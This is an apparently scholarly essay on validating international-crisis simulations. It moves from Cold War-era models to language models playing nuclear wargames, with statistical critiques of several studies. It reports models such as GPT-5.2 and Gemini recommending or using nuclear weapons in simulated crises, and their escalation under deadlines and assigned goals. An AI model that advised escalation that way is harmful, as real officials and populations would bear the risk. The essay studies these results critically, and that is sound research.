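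The proposal fits the older view of validity well, because nobody can write a safety case without first naming the use. It would force a simulation's designer to state whether the models stand for leaders, advisers or a theory, and a reviewer could then ask for the matching evidence. But if "inform policy" covers every idea that an official picks up from a game, the rule would stop harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and officials would probably ignore it. The rule makes more sense where somebody means to rely on the simulation's results, as Peters does with the Hainan percentages. For such uses, Keay's point about thin evidence becomes a reason for caution, because the shortage of real cases that makes simulation attractive also makes its errors hard to notice.

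In the meantime, Panda and Reddie would have language models write scenarios, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, suggest an adversary's possible responses to human players, and sort through hundreds of pages of notes afterwards. None of these tasks requires the model to imitate a leader's judgment, and people can check the work. An article in Defense One (2025) similarly argues that AI is relatively sound where users know the topic and can cross-check the results, and most dangerous where they build an entirely new system to explore a problem they poorly understand. A simulated nuclear crisis between language models clearly falls into the second category.

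### A reality that answers back

All of this assumes that the simulation has a fixed world to match. *Global Models*, a 1985 review of essays in Guetzkow's honour, objected to that assumption. It argued that traditional concepts of validity treat reality as constant and require the model to be changed until it fits. Wargames show that the model can also change reality, because players have intentions and some return to jobs in which they shape the events the game was about. The review therefore called for a broad range of individuals and groups to take part in such models, so that simulation would become a means of changing international relations as well as describing them.

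Hermann and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem. If officials believe a forecast, they may act to bring the event about or to prevent it, so a simulation that correctly warned of a war could look wrong because officials heeded the warning and prevented the war. They also acknowledged a critic's objection to Hermann's earlier work, that a simulation can fail to match the world because researchers have misread the world. When an astronomer predicts an unknown planet and nobody finds it, the fault may lie in the prediction or in the theory of optics behind the telescope. Definitions in international relations were loose and few researchers had confirmed their measures systematically, so Hermann and colleagues thought it was too easy to blame the simulation every time.

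With language models, the influence also comes through the training data. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, ending wars early and how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war, partly so that future models will learn from it. They note that their own article may end up in the training data. If the suggestion works, later models will escalate less in simulated crises, although no government will have changed its behaviour.

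The objection is strongest against tests of predictions about the future. Simulations cannot change the past, so a model that stands for the leaders of 1914 can be wrong about them, even though historians still argue over the record. A simulation also still needs a purpose, even if the world it represents can change. If the purpose is to make officials more careful, a researcher can test whether it does by comparing officials who have taken part with officials who have not.

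## Running it again to see how much results vary

The builders of any simulation can run it twice and see whether the results agree. Hermann measured internal validity by the variance between runs with the same structure and outside inputs, and lower variance means higher internal validity. He calls such runs "intended replications" in the passage Thorson quotes.

The INS could never have produced the same results on every run. Its rules leave a good deal to chance, and the players add more variation. Two groups of students with identical briefings will differ in which players are stubborn or bored. Small differences can also grow. For example, a leader who loses office in the second period cannot sign a treaty in the third.

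Nardin and Cutler (1969), in *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction*, compared two series of INS runs. For each series they calculated 21 correlation coefficients describing how the nations dealt with one another, rather than checking whether the same wars broke out. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Only 2 of the 21 coefficients differed by .20 or more between the two series.

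That is a good result, perhaps about as good as sampling error allows. If each coefficient were based on 200 observations, two correlations near zero would differ by at least .20 through sampling error alone in about one comparison in 20. With 50 observations each, they would differ by that much in about one comparison in three.

But the coefficients only measure how variables are related. If nations that traded heavily also exchanged few threats in both series, the coefficients would agree even if one series was full of wars and the other had none. A user therefore can't learn from them how often the INS produces a war. Runs can also agree with each other without matching the real world. In the combined runs, 10 of the 21 coefficients differed from those of real states by .20 or more.

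### When the world is partly random

Thorson found Hermann's criterion misleading. A simulation with random numbers or human players has a range of possible results, and a researcher may build it partly to find out how wide that range is. Thorson saw no general reason to prefer a narrow range. That preference makes sense only if the world nearly always produces the same result from the same starting conditions, and he thought much of the work on validating the INS assumed this.

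His example was the outbreak of war in 1914, where the chain of events that led to it might have had a true probability of only .3. Suppose one simulation produces the war in ten runs out of ten and another in three out of ten. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in which it happens. The first simulation has a variance of 0 and the second has .21, close to the maximum of .25. The first does better on Hermann's measure, although the second matches the true probability. Sidney Verba had made much the same point in 1964, when he noted that chance may affect both the simulation and the world.

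Thorson also considered the reply that a computer's "random" numbers follow from a starting number, the seed, which could be counted as an input, so two runs with the same seed should match. He thought this reply was no longer convincing once someone asked whether the random-number generator was itself valid. A simpler problem is that fixing the seed makes one draw repeatable but doesn't show what other draws would produce.

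A simulation therefore does not need a small spread of results, but its users do need to know how large the spread is. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the result of a single run is typical, or whether a change to the scenario caused a different result. The source of the spread also matters. A simulation of leaders may reasonably let a prime minister's health vary, because it varies in the world. Variation caused by the order in which a program lists the options on a menu is error, because that order has no counterpart in a cabinet room.

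### Sampling and wording

A language-model crisis study can give different results when repeated because the model samples words at random, because someone reworded the prompt (the text the model receives), or because a company replaced the model with a new version. Rerunning the same prompt on the same model shows only the effect of sampling.

In sampling, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and the program draws one. Lowering the temperature setting makes the likeliest word more likely to be drawn. If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, and at 0 the program always takes the likeliest. An experimenter can make a model look very reliable by setting the temperature to 0. If the model favours a blockade over an air strike by 55% to 45%, it will then recommend the blockade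 every time, which hides how close the choice was.

Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the model represents. A model that a government consulted in a crisis would probably also sample its answers at random, so in a study of AI advisers the variation is part of the finding. If the model represents a president, researchers have to show that presidents vary about as much.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured the effects of both sampling and wording. Their five models are now several generations old, but the method is still useful. Each model advised the American president in a crisis with China over Taiwan, answering in its own words instead of choosing from a list. In each simulation, the researchers drew 20 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of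 1 and compared all 190 pairs.

To compare two answers, the researchers used a program that matches each word in one text with the word in the other that is closest in meaning in context. Their inconsistency score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. They calibrated it by altering answers to general-knowledge questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of .08, rearranging sentences gave .17, and changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave .37. They took a score of .25 or more as a sign that two answers differed at least somewhat in substance.

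All five models' answers varied far more than rephrasing alone would explain. GPT-4's varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o mini's least. The answers became more alike when the researchers asked the models to respond to a particular incident, in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, perhaps because there were fewer sensible responses. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models.

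However, the score does not measure how dangerous the variation is. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored .73, as high as the most inconsistent set, though both plans were cautious. In one answer, the United States goes to the United Nations, strengthens its naval task force, withdraws a damaged destroyer for repairs and sends no more troops for now. In the other, it asks for a closed session of the Security Council, sets up a hotline, spends $200 million on automated defences and lets crews use flares and sound cannons.

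To test the effect of wording, Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to 0, wrote three equivalent versions of every bullet point in the prompt, and combined these into 20 prompts with the same meaning. The answers still differed in substance, but much less than the answers to one prompt at a temperature of 1. For most of the models, rewording had about the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.2. The paper's abstract makes wording sound more important, because it reports that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than sampling. The larger effects came from a second set of prompts that changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision, and a good adviser might well answer those differently.

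Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. In the oranium game of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch, so the game offers a range of pressure levels instead. A percentage from such a study therefore applies to one way of asking the question, and readers should want to see results for several.

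### The same question five times

When a model chooses from fixed options, it is easier to see whether its answers vary between two cautious plans or between peace and war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 151 scenarios. It is a joint project of the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. In one, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

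By changing the country that receives the advice and adding sentences to the text, the researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They gave every prompt to every model five times at a temperature of 1, which produced about 380,000 answers. The results for escalation were:

| Model | All five answers identical | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt | Answers recommending nuclear threat or use |
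|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 20% |

Across all models, the five answers were identical for 43% of the escalation prompts. Requiring all five to match is a strict test, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would meet it on only about 44% of prompts. At least four of the five answers agreed on 67% of prompts. It is more troubling that, on 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11% of prompts, the answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all, so a single run of such a prompt would be close to useless as a description of the model.

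Some of this variation comes from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled on every run because models can favour certain positions in a list. The design cannot separate the effect of order on the five answers from the effect of sampling. Position seems to have had little effect in the escalation scenarios. With five options, each position should attract 20% of the choices, and the actual shares ran from about 17% to 23%. The effect was much larger in the arms-control scenarios, which have only two options. Llama picked whichever came second 65% of the time, so it would have looked like a keen supporter of arms control if the researchers had always listed cooperation second.

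The results support Thorson's objection. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also most often recommended actually using nuclear weapons, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek often recommended nuclear options, but 78% of those answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A government might find the more consistent model easier to plan around, but that does not make its advice safer. Jensen and colleagues don't say how much consistency would be enough. They also have no human answers for comparison, and experts might vary too if asked the same question five times.

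They also tested a version of each escalation prompt with added sentences saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Compared with the plain version, this raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the added sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's recommendations changed significantly. The choice of country had a larger effect. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States.

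These differences don't count as unreliability in Hermann's sense, because the inputs changed. A threat to national survival is a reason to consider stronger measures, and North Korea's position is different from America's. An adviser that ignored both would give consistent but bad advice. The benchmark lacks neutral paraphrases like those of Shrivastava and colleagues, which would show how much the answers vary when only the wording changes.

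Scale AI's short project account, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), recommends that evaluators repeat every prompt, shuffle the options, vary the country and the framing, and report results for each scenario as well as overall averages. Many headline figures from crisis games are poorly supported by that standard.

A difference between two conditions can be stable even when individual answers vary. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) compared how often war broke out under different rules. The main pattern held within each of four models, when the author dropped any one model from the data, and when the author adjusted for some models being more warlike than others. When the game had a finite number of periods, every model went to war every time. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one unusual model or run. The author also notes that results might depend on the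 wording of the prompt, but none of these three checks tests that.

### What 21 games can establish

Payne has far fewer runs than the benchmark because each run is a whole game. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all of his findings.

Take the best-known result, that tactical nuclear weapons came into use in 20 of the 21 games. If we treat the games as independent draws from some large population of possible games, what might the true rate be? The usual textbook formula gives a range of 86% to 104%, which cannot be right. The Wilson interval behaves better when a proportion is close to 0 or 1. For a proportion p in n games, its two ends are

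(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 20/21 and n = 21, the interval runs from about 77% to 99%. Nuclear use was therefore common under Payne's rules, and no reasonable allowance for luck will make it rare. But "95%" is more exact than the evidence.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the games are not independent. The same three models played each other repeatedly in seven scenarios, and a habit of one model affects every game it plays. If the 21 games were only as informative as ten independent ones, the lower end of the interval would fall to about 66%. Jensen and colleagues deal with a similar problem by treating the scenario as the unit of analysis, so that thousands of answers to variants of one scenario do not count as thousands of separate observations.

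The interval also assumes the same mix of scenarios, and the mix mattered a lot for GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. The Wilson intervals, 3% to 56% and 68% to 100%, do not overlap, so the shift is probably real despite the small number of games. The overall figure of 64% averages two very different rates, and a tournament with more deadlines would have produced a higher figure. It is less clear whether the deadline itself caused the shift, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an expected nuclear first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two.

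Counts of zero need even more care. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached all-out strategic nuclear war in its 14 appearances, and Payne writes of its "bright red line" against such a war. If Claude's true rate were r, the chance of seeing no case in 14 appearances would be (1 − r)¹⁴, which falls to 5% when r is about 19%. The zero is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to roughly one in five. (The game Claude played against itself counts as two appearances. Counting it once gives 13 games and a limit of about 21%.) Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 appearances without a single case.

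Claude's count of zero also doesn't distinguish it from its rivals. Gemini reached all-out war in one of its 14 appearances and GPT-5.2 in two. If two such events fell at random among the 28 appearances of Claude and GPT-5.2, both would fall to GPT-5.2 about one time in four. Only Gemini ever chose all-out war. Both times GPT-5.2 reached it, the model had picked a lower rung of the ladder, and the program's random accidents escalated its choice to all-out war.

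Claude's record of never reaching all-out war may also owe something to luck, because the simulation's random accidents could have pushed it there. Payne counts ten instances in which Claude reached the rung where a state threatens the enemy's cities, two steps below all-out war. At nuclear levels, an accident has a probability of 5% to 15% and moves the choice up by one to three rungs. If the probability was 10% each time and the three jumps were equally likely, ten choices of that rung would have had about an even chance of ending in all-out war at least once.

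Claude repeatedly stopped at the same rung and explained in its written reasoning that it wanted to show resolve without using strategic weapons. This is better evidence for a red line than the zero, because such clustering would be surprising if Claude had no particular limit. A few hundred more games would test the idea properly, which is more practical with language models than with students, who cannot play 300 crises in a week.

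### New versions, and one model in two studies

More games with Claude Sonnet 4 would not show for certain how its successors would behave. Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon, and he sees some signs that the patterns might persist. In an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, older models from the same three companies played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a standard game about whether to cooperate or betray. Google's model played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models cooperated even when doing so hurt their results, and Anthropic's played flexibly. Payne finds striking parallels with the styles in his nuclear games. But three loose similarities are weak evidence, and models from the same company can differ. Of the four OpenAI models that Shrivastava and colleagues tested, GPT-4 was the most inconsistent and GPT-4o mini was among the least.

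Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the model versions they used, which they list with the dates of access, from July to October 2026. This lets a later researcher give the same prompts to a new model and see what has changed. Payne has published his code, so others can do the same with his games. Until someone does, researchers can only guess from the earlier results how a new version will behave.

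A change of version cannot explain every disagreement between studies, however. GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and the benchmark. It recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers on escalation, but used them in 9 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games. A game offers many chances to strike, but at a rate of one in 10,000 per decision, GPT-5.2 would do so in less than 0.2% of games lasting 16 turns, about Payne's average. Sampling cannot explain a difference that large, so most of it must come from the set-up. In the benchmark, the model gives a single recommendation. Payne's program keeps a running score of territory and rewards the side that escalates further, and in some scenarios the models are told that whoever is behind at the deadline loses everything.

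## Checking the rules, goals and menus of action

If changing the set-up can take GPT-5.2 from almost never recommending nuclear weapons to using them in most of its games, the set-up needs checking as carefully as the model. Hermann's criterion for this is variable-parameter validity, which involves comparing a simulation's variables and parameters with their real-world counterparts. A variable is a quantity that changes during a run, such as a nation's stock of force in the INS. A parameter is a setting the builder fixes in advance, such as the rate at which that force decays.

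In the INS, force decays by 20%, 30% or 40% each period. If a period stands for a year, a nation that buys no arms will lose about half of its force in two years at the 30% rate. Warships last for decades, but a conscript's training may fade within months. Nobody can say whether 30% a year is too fast, because the INS combines ships, soldiers and everything else into a single measure of force.

Thorson called this the problem of aggregation. Each variable in the INS combines so many things that one should not expect it to have a simple counterpart in the world. Only someone who claimed that the INS had the same structure as the world would have to expect that, and Thorson found no such claim in Guetzkow's or Hermann's writing.

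When a simulation's quantities have no simple counterparts, much depends on measurement. Measuring something means assigning numbers to it so that arithmetic with the numbers reflects a fact about the thing. Two one-kilogram bags of flour balance a two-kilogram bag, so adding weights makes sense. The INS adds the forces of a nation and its allies to work out how safe the population feels. But two armies may be worth less than their sum if their radios and ammunition are incompatible, or more if they cover each other's weaknesses. Thorson guessed that simple addition would not work for such quantities, and he knew of nobody who had worked out what would. Until somebody did, he thought, one could apply the criterion to the INS only intuitively.

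He also thought this work had to come early. His group at Ohio State had experimented with *World Dynamics*, Jay Forrester's computer model of the whole world, and concluded that once a complex simulation exists, it is too late to take its concepts apart. Researchers then tend to run experiments on the simulation and compare only its broad patterns with reality.

The language-model studies have the same two problems. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models, despite having nuclear superiority of 57% to 43%. He treats this as a challenge to structural realism, the theory that material power decides what happens between states. But it is unclear what a 57% share of nuclear power would correspond to in the real world. If each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, a 14-point lead might give no advantage, and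 the losses would then not surprise a realist.

Escalation scores raise the measurement problem. In the scoring that Rivera and colleagues devised, a peaceful act such as opening negotiations counts −2 and a nuclear strike counts 60. Thirty peaceful acts would therefore cancel one nuclear strike, although no foreign ministry would treat them as equivalent. The scores can still rank runs from calmer to more violent, which is enough for many purposes. Percentages computed from them are less reliable because they depend on where the scale has its zero. If one set of instructions gives an average score of 6.37 and another gives 2.76, the reduction is 57%. Adding five points to every score would shrink the reduction to 32% without changing anything the nations did.

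Some mismatches are easier to find because they are in the scenario's story rather than its numbers. *Scenario Designs* (deLeon 1973), written at RAND, discusses Richard Brody's INS experiment on the spread of nuclear weapons. Scholars often cited Brody's results to illustrate the dilemmas that more nuclear powers would bring. They overlooked that several countries in his scenario acquired the weapons simultaneously, whereas real countries had acquired them one after another. Brody later conceded the inaccuracy but pointed out that nobody writing at the time had distinguished between simultaneous and successive acquisition. The mismatch could well affect the result, because a newcomer that faces several other newcomers is in a different position from one that faces only established powers.

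deLeon thought the literature neglected scenarios in general, and noted that Hermann's own book on simulated foreign-policy crises never discusses how to construct one.

Making everything as detailed as possible would be a mistake. Garry Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, a RAND survey of the field, complained that many computer simulations "make a fetish of" realism, and named TEMPER as a bad case. Such simulations need enormous amounts of data, and hardly anyone can follow their logic. Like Hermann, Brewer held that validation depends on a simulation's purpose, and he observed that people rarely connected the two in practice. For a language-model crisis study whose main result is a rate of escalation, the settings to check are those that could plausibly change that rate: what the players are told to achieve, how long they have, which moves they can make, and who decides what the moves cause.

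### One explosion, three simulations

In 1969 Hayward Alker and Ronald Brunner published *Simulating International Conflict*, which compared how three simulations handled the same event, a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. The three were the INS, TEMPER, and a political-military exercise with experienced officials. The exercise ended in nuclear war between East and West, but there was no evident danger of war in the INS or TEMPER.

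Alker and Brunner looked for the cause mainly in what went into each simulation. The exercise used the names of real states, and its players knew a lot about them. The sharply defined problem seems to have acted as a catalyst. Alker and Brunner did not conclude that one simulation was better than the others, because they thought that depended on how it was used. Each simulation contains a theory of international politics, stated or not, and running the same event through all three shows what each theory leads to.

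This is strong evidence that the design can decide whether a crisis ends in war, but weak evidence about which part of the design did so, because the three designs differ in almost everything. TEMPER moves a week at a time, which is very coarse for a crisis that might be over in an afternoon. The INS uses fictional nations, usually run by students. An exercise has umpires, and Bloomfield's umpires at Dedham had shown how far they could push the players towards a fight. Any of these features could explain the difference in outcomes.

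Although the three simulations differed greatly in design, the crisis in each centred on East Germany or elsewhere in Eastern Europe. A result that appears across such different designs deserves more trust than one found in only one, but the agreement here may be partly because people in the 1960s expected trouble in that region.

### What happened when Red received an objective

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had the same problem with language models. They expected their AI players, Red and Blue, to escalate, because studies by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues had found escalation. In their first case, the two states went as far as non-operational nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes. The states avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations.

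In the first two cases, the players set their own agendas. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the long-standing dispute on its terms, and this time the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may depend on a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition, but they admit that three cases with "just a few runs each" cannot settle the question. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no assigned goals at first and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The model may also have differed, since League and Dawson don't name theirs.

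It helps to lay the studies out by these two features.

| | Players choose from a menu | Players write their own moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals assigned** | Rivera and colleagues: most models escalated. Payne: tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games | League and Dawson, third case: nuclear use |
| **No goals assigned** | No game in these studies | League and Dawson, first two cases: no war |

The results in the right-hand column suggest that the objective was the cause. Free text alone was evidently not enough to keep the peace, which broke down when Red got its orders. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. If "a few" meant three per case, and all six runs without an objective avoided nuclear use while all three with one did not, the probability of such a clean split by chance would be only 1 in 84. But League and Dawson do not report the results run by run. The empty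 cell also leaves the menu's effect untested, so a list that includes nuclear strikes might lead to nuclear use even among players with no goal.

Panda and Reddie's explanation is the models' training data, which contains many arguments for escalating and few for backing down. They add that even the academic surveys and wargames on nuclear decisions concentrate on situations where leaders are already considering nuclear use, and that the literature as a whole treats victory as preferable to defeat. A model in a losing position would have been trained on a great deal of text about how to avoid losing and very little about how to accept it.

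If the training texts alone made the models aggressive, League and Dawson's first two cases should have gone worse than they did. But the texts could still determine the form of an escalation that the objective starts. Red's orders did not mention nuclear weapons, and a player told to settle a border dispute on its own terms could have tried money, patience or the United Nations. Something led the model from that objective to a nuclear strike, and the literature on coercion in its training texts is an obvious candidate.

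Panda and Reddie also find it reasonable to suspect that the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, makes models more likely to escalate. The evidence suggests the opposite, since GPT-4-Base, the only model in Rivera and colleagues' study without that training, escalated most.

### Deadlines, briefings and accidents

Payne's results contain evidence on both sides. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its median peak on Payne's numerical scale, which runs from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), also rose from 175, a level of nuclear posturing, to 900. It did better with a deadline too, winning six of eight games.

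Claude Sonnet 4's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game, while GPT-5.2's level of violence changed, which suggests that neither the game nor the model alone sets the level. Most likely, the two models respond differently to the same pressure. This isn't certain, because Claude was already so close to the top of the scale that it had little room to rise, and because the deadlines came with particular stories. Payne replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which makes the time limit a better explanation than the story. That is a fair argument for Claude, but it is the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour that needs explaining. An easy and direct test would be to play the same story with and without the sentence about the deadline.

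Hermann made short decision time part of his definition of a crisis, along with surprise and a threat to important goals, so some time pressure belongs in the simulation. But his definition concerns the time left to respond before the situation changes, whereas a game ends at its last turn and players don't face what follows. Two of Payne's twelve deadline games ended with a knockout nuclear strike exactly on the deadline. A real president who launched then would still have to govern afterward, perhaps with enemy missiles on the way. The constant wars in the finite games of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* are another reason to suspect that fixed endings encourage escalation. But half of Payne's deadline games finished more than two turns early, so a last-minute gamble can't explain those.

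The briefings also need checking, because anyone describing a model's personality should first discount the traits that the experimenter assigned. Payne describes Gemini as "The Madman", a player that cultivates a reputation for unpredictability. But in the game that Claude played against itself, one of the two Claudes wrote about "my unpredictable reputation" on the first turn, before it had done anything. Payne's note explains that the instructions described that state's leader as unpredictable. Gemini wrote in similar terms on the first turn of one of its games. The briefing doesn't explain everything, since Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none, even though GPT-5.2 must have played the same leader at least once, in the game against itself.

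A similar problem affects one of Payne's theoretical findings. Power transition theory predicts that rising powers take risks while they have the chance. In every game that put a rising power against a declining one, the models reasoned about a closing window of opportunity, and Payne counts this as support for the theory. But in one of these games, Claude noted that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Because the instructions had supplied the idea that the theory predicts, the finding is evidence that the models read their instructions rather than evidence for the theory.

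Roles may affect other studies in the same way. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others in which models acted most aggressively when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. In the 2026 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended nuclear options three times as often for North Korea as for the United States. The models and the questions both changed between the two benchmarks, so neither result supports a general rule about countries.

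Accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars in Payne's tournament. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 ("Final Nuclear Warning") in one and 725 ("Expanded Nuclear Campaign") in the other, and had described the second move as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne explains this clearly in the main text, but still writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. That wording treats an accident as a decision, and readers of the headlines will make the same mistake.

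Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Simulating them is sensible, since real crises have had plenty, but Payne's rule only makes actions harsher. In a real crisis, an order may also fail to arrive, a missile may fail to launch, or a commander may hesitate. Payne's rule therefore adds escalation even if both players are steady, and nobody knows the right rate of accidents per turn. The simplest remedy is to publish two counts, one of what the models chose and one of what happened after the accidents.

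The menu does not seem to be the main reason the models never made a concession. Eight of its 30 options were concessions, so picking at random would have produced about 174 of them in roughly 650 choices. The models' most conciliatory choice was "Return to Start Line", which has a value of 0 and which they chose 45 times. Payne wonders whether training makes models unable to capitulate, or whether they treat every concession as fatal to their reputation.

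A simpler explanation may be that the rules discourage compromise. In a game that counts territory and rewards escalation, a player who concedes something only loses points. The Cuban missile crisis ended with the Soviet Union removing its missiles from Cuba and the United States promising publicly not to invade and privately to remove its missiles from Turkey. Both leaders could present the result at home as a success. Unless a simulation can represent such an outcome, the absence of compromise shouldn't count against the players.

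### Fifty extra words

Elbaum and Panter varied the settings of Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation game. They kept the neutral opening, the 14 days and the 27 actions, but had a single small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, play all eight nations. Its developers had given it little training to avoid harmful answers, so Elbaum and Panter expected it to escalate quickly and regarded it as a hard test. They ran each version of the game ten times.

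| Version | Average escalation score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

They also tried adding a 50-word summary of what researchers know about escalation, which lowered the average by only 8%. The instruction to write private thoughts about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before each nation acted worked much better, though it also added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Violent escalation fell by more than 80%. Nuclear actions fell to zero, from about six across all ten runs, judging by the baseline figures.

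Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, because users without technical training can control the tendency to escalate at no cost. Their experiment shows that the original game's results depend heavily on its settings, but not that the danger is under control. One small model played all the games, and even the best instruction only lowered the average score on the last day from 11.1 to 6.5, still well above zero. Users also have to include the instruction. An officer who forgets it, or whose superior has asked for options that will force the enemy to back down, will get different advice.

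Lowering the temperature makes a model more predictable, but there is no obvious reason why it should also make the model more peaceful. The scoring may explain part of the effect. If a model has a 97% chance of picking an action that scores 0 and a 3% chance of picking one that scores 60, its average score is 1.8. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of the violent action to about 0.1% and the average score to 0.06, although the model's ranking of the two actions is unchanged. On a scale that runs from −2 to 60, random choices nearly always push the average up. Nuclear strikes were too rare in Elbaum and Panter's games to account for much of the drop, but the same reasoning applies to the other violent options.

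The de-escalation instruction and League and Dawson's third case together suggest that a sentence or two about what the player should prioritize can move the result in either direction. The model did not change in either experiment.

### When the umpire is a language model

Someone has to decide what each player's move causes. The control team did this in the older exercises, and deLeon notes that this put it in a position to drive most of the game. In Rivera and colleagues' game, and in Elbaum and Panter's version of it, a language model does part of this job by writing a daily summary that goes to every nation.

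A model-written summary could itself add to the escalation, as an invented example shows. On the third day, Purple moves a brigade to its border for an exercise. A bare record would read "Purple moved one brigade to its border." But the model writing the summary was trained on thousands of news stories and thrillers in which troops at a border mean trouble, so it writes that Purple's provocative deployment has sharply raised tensions in the region. Orange would have ignored the brigade, but it mobilises because of the reported tensions. The mobilisation is real, and the next summary exaggerates it too.

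Small exaggerations can accumulate. If each summary made events sound 10% more severe than they were, and the nations responded in proportion, the severity would grow by a factor of about 3.5 between the first day and the fourteenth (1.1 to the 13th power). The 10% is hypothetical, but any steady bias would compound. Panda and Reddie's point about training texts applies to the umpire as much as to the players, and an umpire's bias affects all eight nations at once.

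Rivera and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write every summary, which kept their comparison of five models fair because all five played under the same umpire. But the tendency all five showed to escalate, even from a neutral start, could partly be due to GPT-3.5.

Researchers can test for this with little effort by giving the record of moves from a finished game to several umpires: GPT-3.5, a newer model, a person, and a program that lists the moves and their fixed effects without comment. Readers who don't know which umpire wrote which account then rate how dangerous the situation sounds. If GPT-3.5's accounts consistently sound more dangerous than the plain list, GPT-3.5 is adding a sense of danger to the moves it reports. Replaying the game with the plain list would show how much this addition affects the players.

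A formula is no guarantee of neutrality either, as the territorial rewards in Payne's game show. Its advantage is that anyone can read it.

### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose to start with one scenario and one fixed version of one model, and to vary whether the model is given goals and whether it chooses from a menu or responds in free text. This gives four groups, one for each cell of the table above, including the empty one. Comparing the rows shows the effect of the goals, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the menu.

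How many runs would this take? The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose nuclear weapons come into use in 50% of the runs with a goal and in 20% of those without one. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The standard formula for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, gives the number of runs in each group:

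n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.2 and p̄ = 0.35, this comes to about 39 runs per group, or 156 for all four. The number rises quickly as the difference between p₁ and p₂ shrinks, because the squared difference is in the denominator.

A menu may also matter only when there is a goal. For example, nuclear weapons might be used in 50% of runs with both a goal and a menu, but in 20% of runs in each of the other three groups. Detecting that the menu's effect depends on the goal would require more runs, about 64 per group or 256 in all. This agrees with League and Dawson's own estimate of a few hundred runs.

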